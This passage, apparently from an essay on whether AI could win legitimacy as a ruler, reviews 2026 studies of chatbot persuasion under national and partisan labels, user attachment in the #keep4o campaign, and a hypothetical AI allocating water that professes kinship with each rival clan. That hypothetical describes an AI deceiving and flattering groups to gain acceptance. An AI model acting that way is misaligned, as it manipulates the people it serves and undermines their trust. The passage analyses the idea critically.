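Nationality had a weaker effect in another experiment. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, told 403 American adults that they would debate a new chatbot. Half heard that it was DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and half that it was ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's view on government surveillance or social media.

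Before the debate, people who expected a Chinese chatbot trusted its intentions and integrity less than people who expected an American one, but thought it just as competent. After three rounds of argument, both groups had moved towards the chatbot's position by about the same amount. The Chinese label did not make people argue back more or concede less. People with an inflated and defensive pride in their country changed their minds less, whether the chatbot was Chinese or American.

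The label was only a sentence or two of introduction, and a company in China is not the Chinese state. Still, these Americans were suspicious of a rival country's machine and then accepted its arguments anyway. In the Afghan survey by Lyall, Blair and Imai, group membership affected whom people blamed for real injuries. Losing an argument about social media does people no harm, so it may give them little reason to care who is speaking.

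*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) found much the same with political party. The researchers built a left-leaning chatbot and a right-leaning one, and 705 Americans used them to check news headlines in two experiments. In the first, everyone used both. The researchers listed the news outlets each chatbot drew on, such as The Guardian or Fox News, but didn't describe either as liberal or conservative. In the second, people could choose which to use. The paper also cites early research on the social network X, where Republicans tended to check facts with Grok, a chatbot configured to give conservative answers, rather than with the more neutral Perplexity.

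In the two experiments, the chatbot's politics mattered little once people had asked it a question. Both chatbots reduced trust in false headlines and raised trust in true ones, whichever side the user was on. The one exception was that a chatbot from the opposing side did less to make people believe true headlines from that side. Participants also followed the chatbots when the chatbots were wrong, so their willingness to follow either one was not a sign of careful judgement.

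A warning about bias does seem to make a difference. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot changes fewer minds when people think it is politically biased. It measured how firmly 2,144 people held on to mistaken beliefs. The result is compatible with the other two if people care less about where a machine comes from than about whether it is working against them. People would have to infer this from "Made in China", but a warning that the chatbot is biased makes it explicit. None of the three studies tested this explanation.

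People also seem willing to let a chatbot speak for a group. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 Americans spent ten minutes discussing the environment with a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the party they opposed. Afterwards they had a more accurate idea of what that party's supporters thought, and they felt warmer towards them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most participants gave a chatbot at least a middling score for how accurately it represented its assigned party's views.

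A party's supporters might accept that a chatbot describes their views well and still laugh at the idea that it belongs to the party, let alone leads it. In this research, a group label seemed to affect which machine people chose, and how far they trusted it at first, more than whether they accepted what it told them. Identity legitimacy requires more than this, because people have to accept that the machine has the right to decide for them, and no experiment tested that.

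### Private attachment and shared allegiance

When a people accept a ruler as one of their own, each knows that the others do too. Two men will cross a mountain pass to fetch medicine for a clinic because their neighbours have paid for it and expect them to go, and they would be ashamed to refuse. This kind of allegiance holds a group together partly because its members enforce it on each other.

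Attachment to a chatbot usually doesn't give users a shared identity. One user loved Rui, another loved Hugh and a third lost Solace, and none of them had ever met the others' companions. Suppose everyone in a valley had a companion like these, and every companion advised keeping children with measles at home. Many parents might comply because they trusted their own companion. But a mother who ignored the advice would be disloyal only to her own chatbot, and that disloyalty would give her neighbours no reason to reproach her.

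The #keep4o campaign partly turned private attachments into a common cause. People posted in 38 languages, one wrote "We are a family", and supporters brought hundreds of paper cranes to the vigil. The campaign has its own founding story, with a villain and dates to remember. So a group can rally around a machine. But this group formed when a company took the machine away, it stayed small, and its members were demanding a service rather than accepting a ruler. They were also putting up with far less than the South Sudanese who forgave their government's failures.

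### One machine with many identities

An AI provider could try to be an insider to everybody by speaking to each family in its own dialect, quoting its scriptures and praising its ancestors. Republicans' preference for Grok suggests that this would attract users, and a human official can't do it nearly as well. It might still fail, but no experiment has tested it, so the reasons that follow are theoretical.

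An AI that allocates water between two clans disputing a spring might talk to one as a fellow Pashtun and to the other as a fellow Hazara. If a man from each clan then compared messages at the market, both would learn that it says the same warm things to the enemy. The AI gives up nothing by professing kinship, so its claims were never good evidence of commitment, and everyone would now see this. It would also have lost the advantage of being a stranger. Genoa's clans could accept a podestà because he belonged to neither of them, but neither would have trusted a podestà who had secretly claimed to be a cousin of both.

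GPT-4o's users are a partial counterexample. They compared notes in public every day and knew that the same model was playing thousands of different companions, yet this didn't seem to weaken their attachment. People also forgive a politician who wears a different hat in every town. But Rui's user had nothing to lose if Hugh was kind to somebody else. Two clans that share a spring can't both have the water, so the danger is probably greatest where the AI has to decide between people it has flattered.
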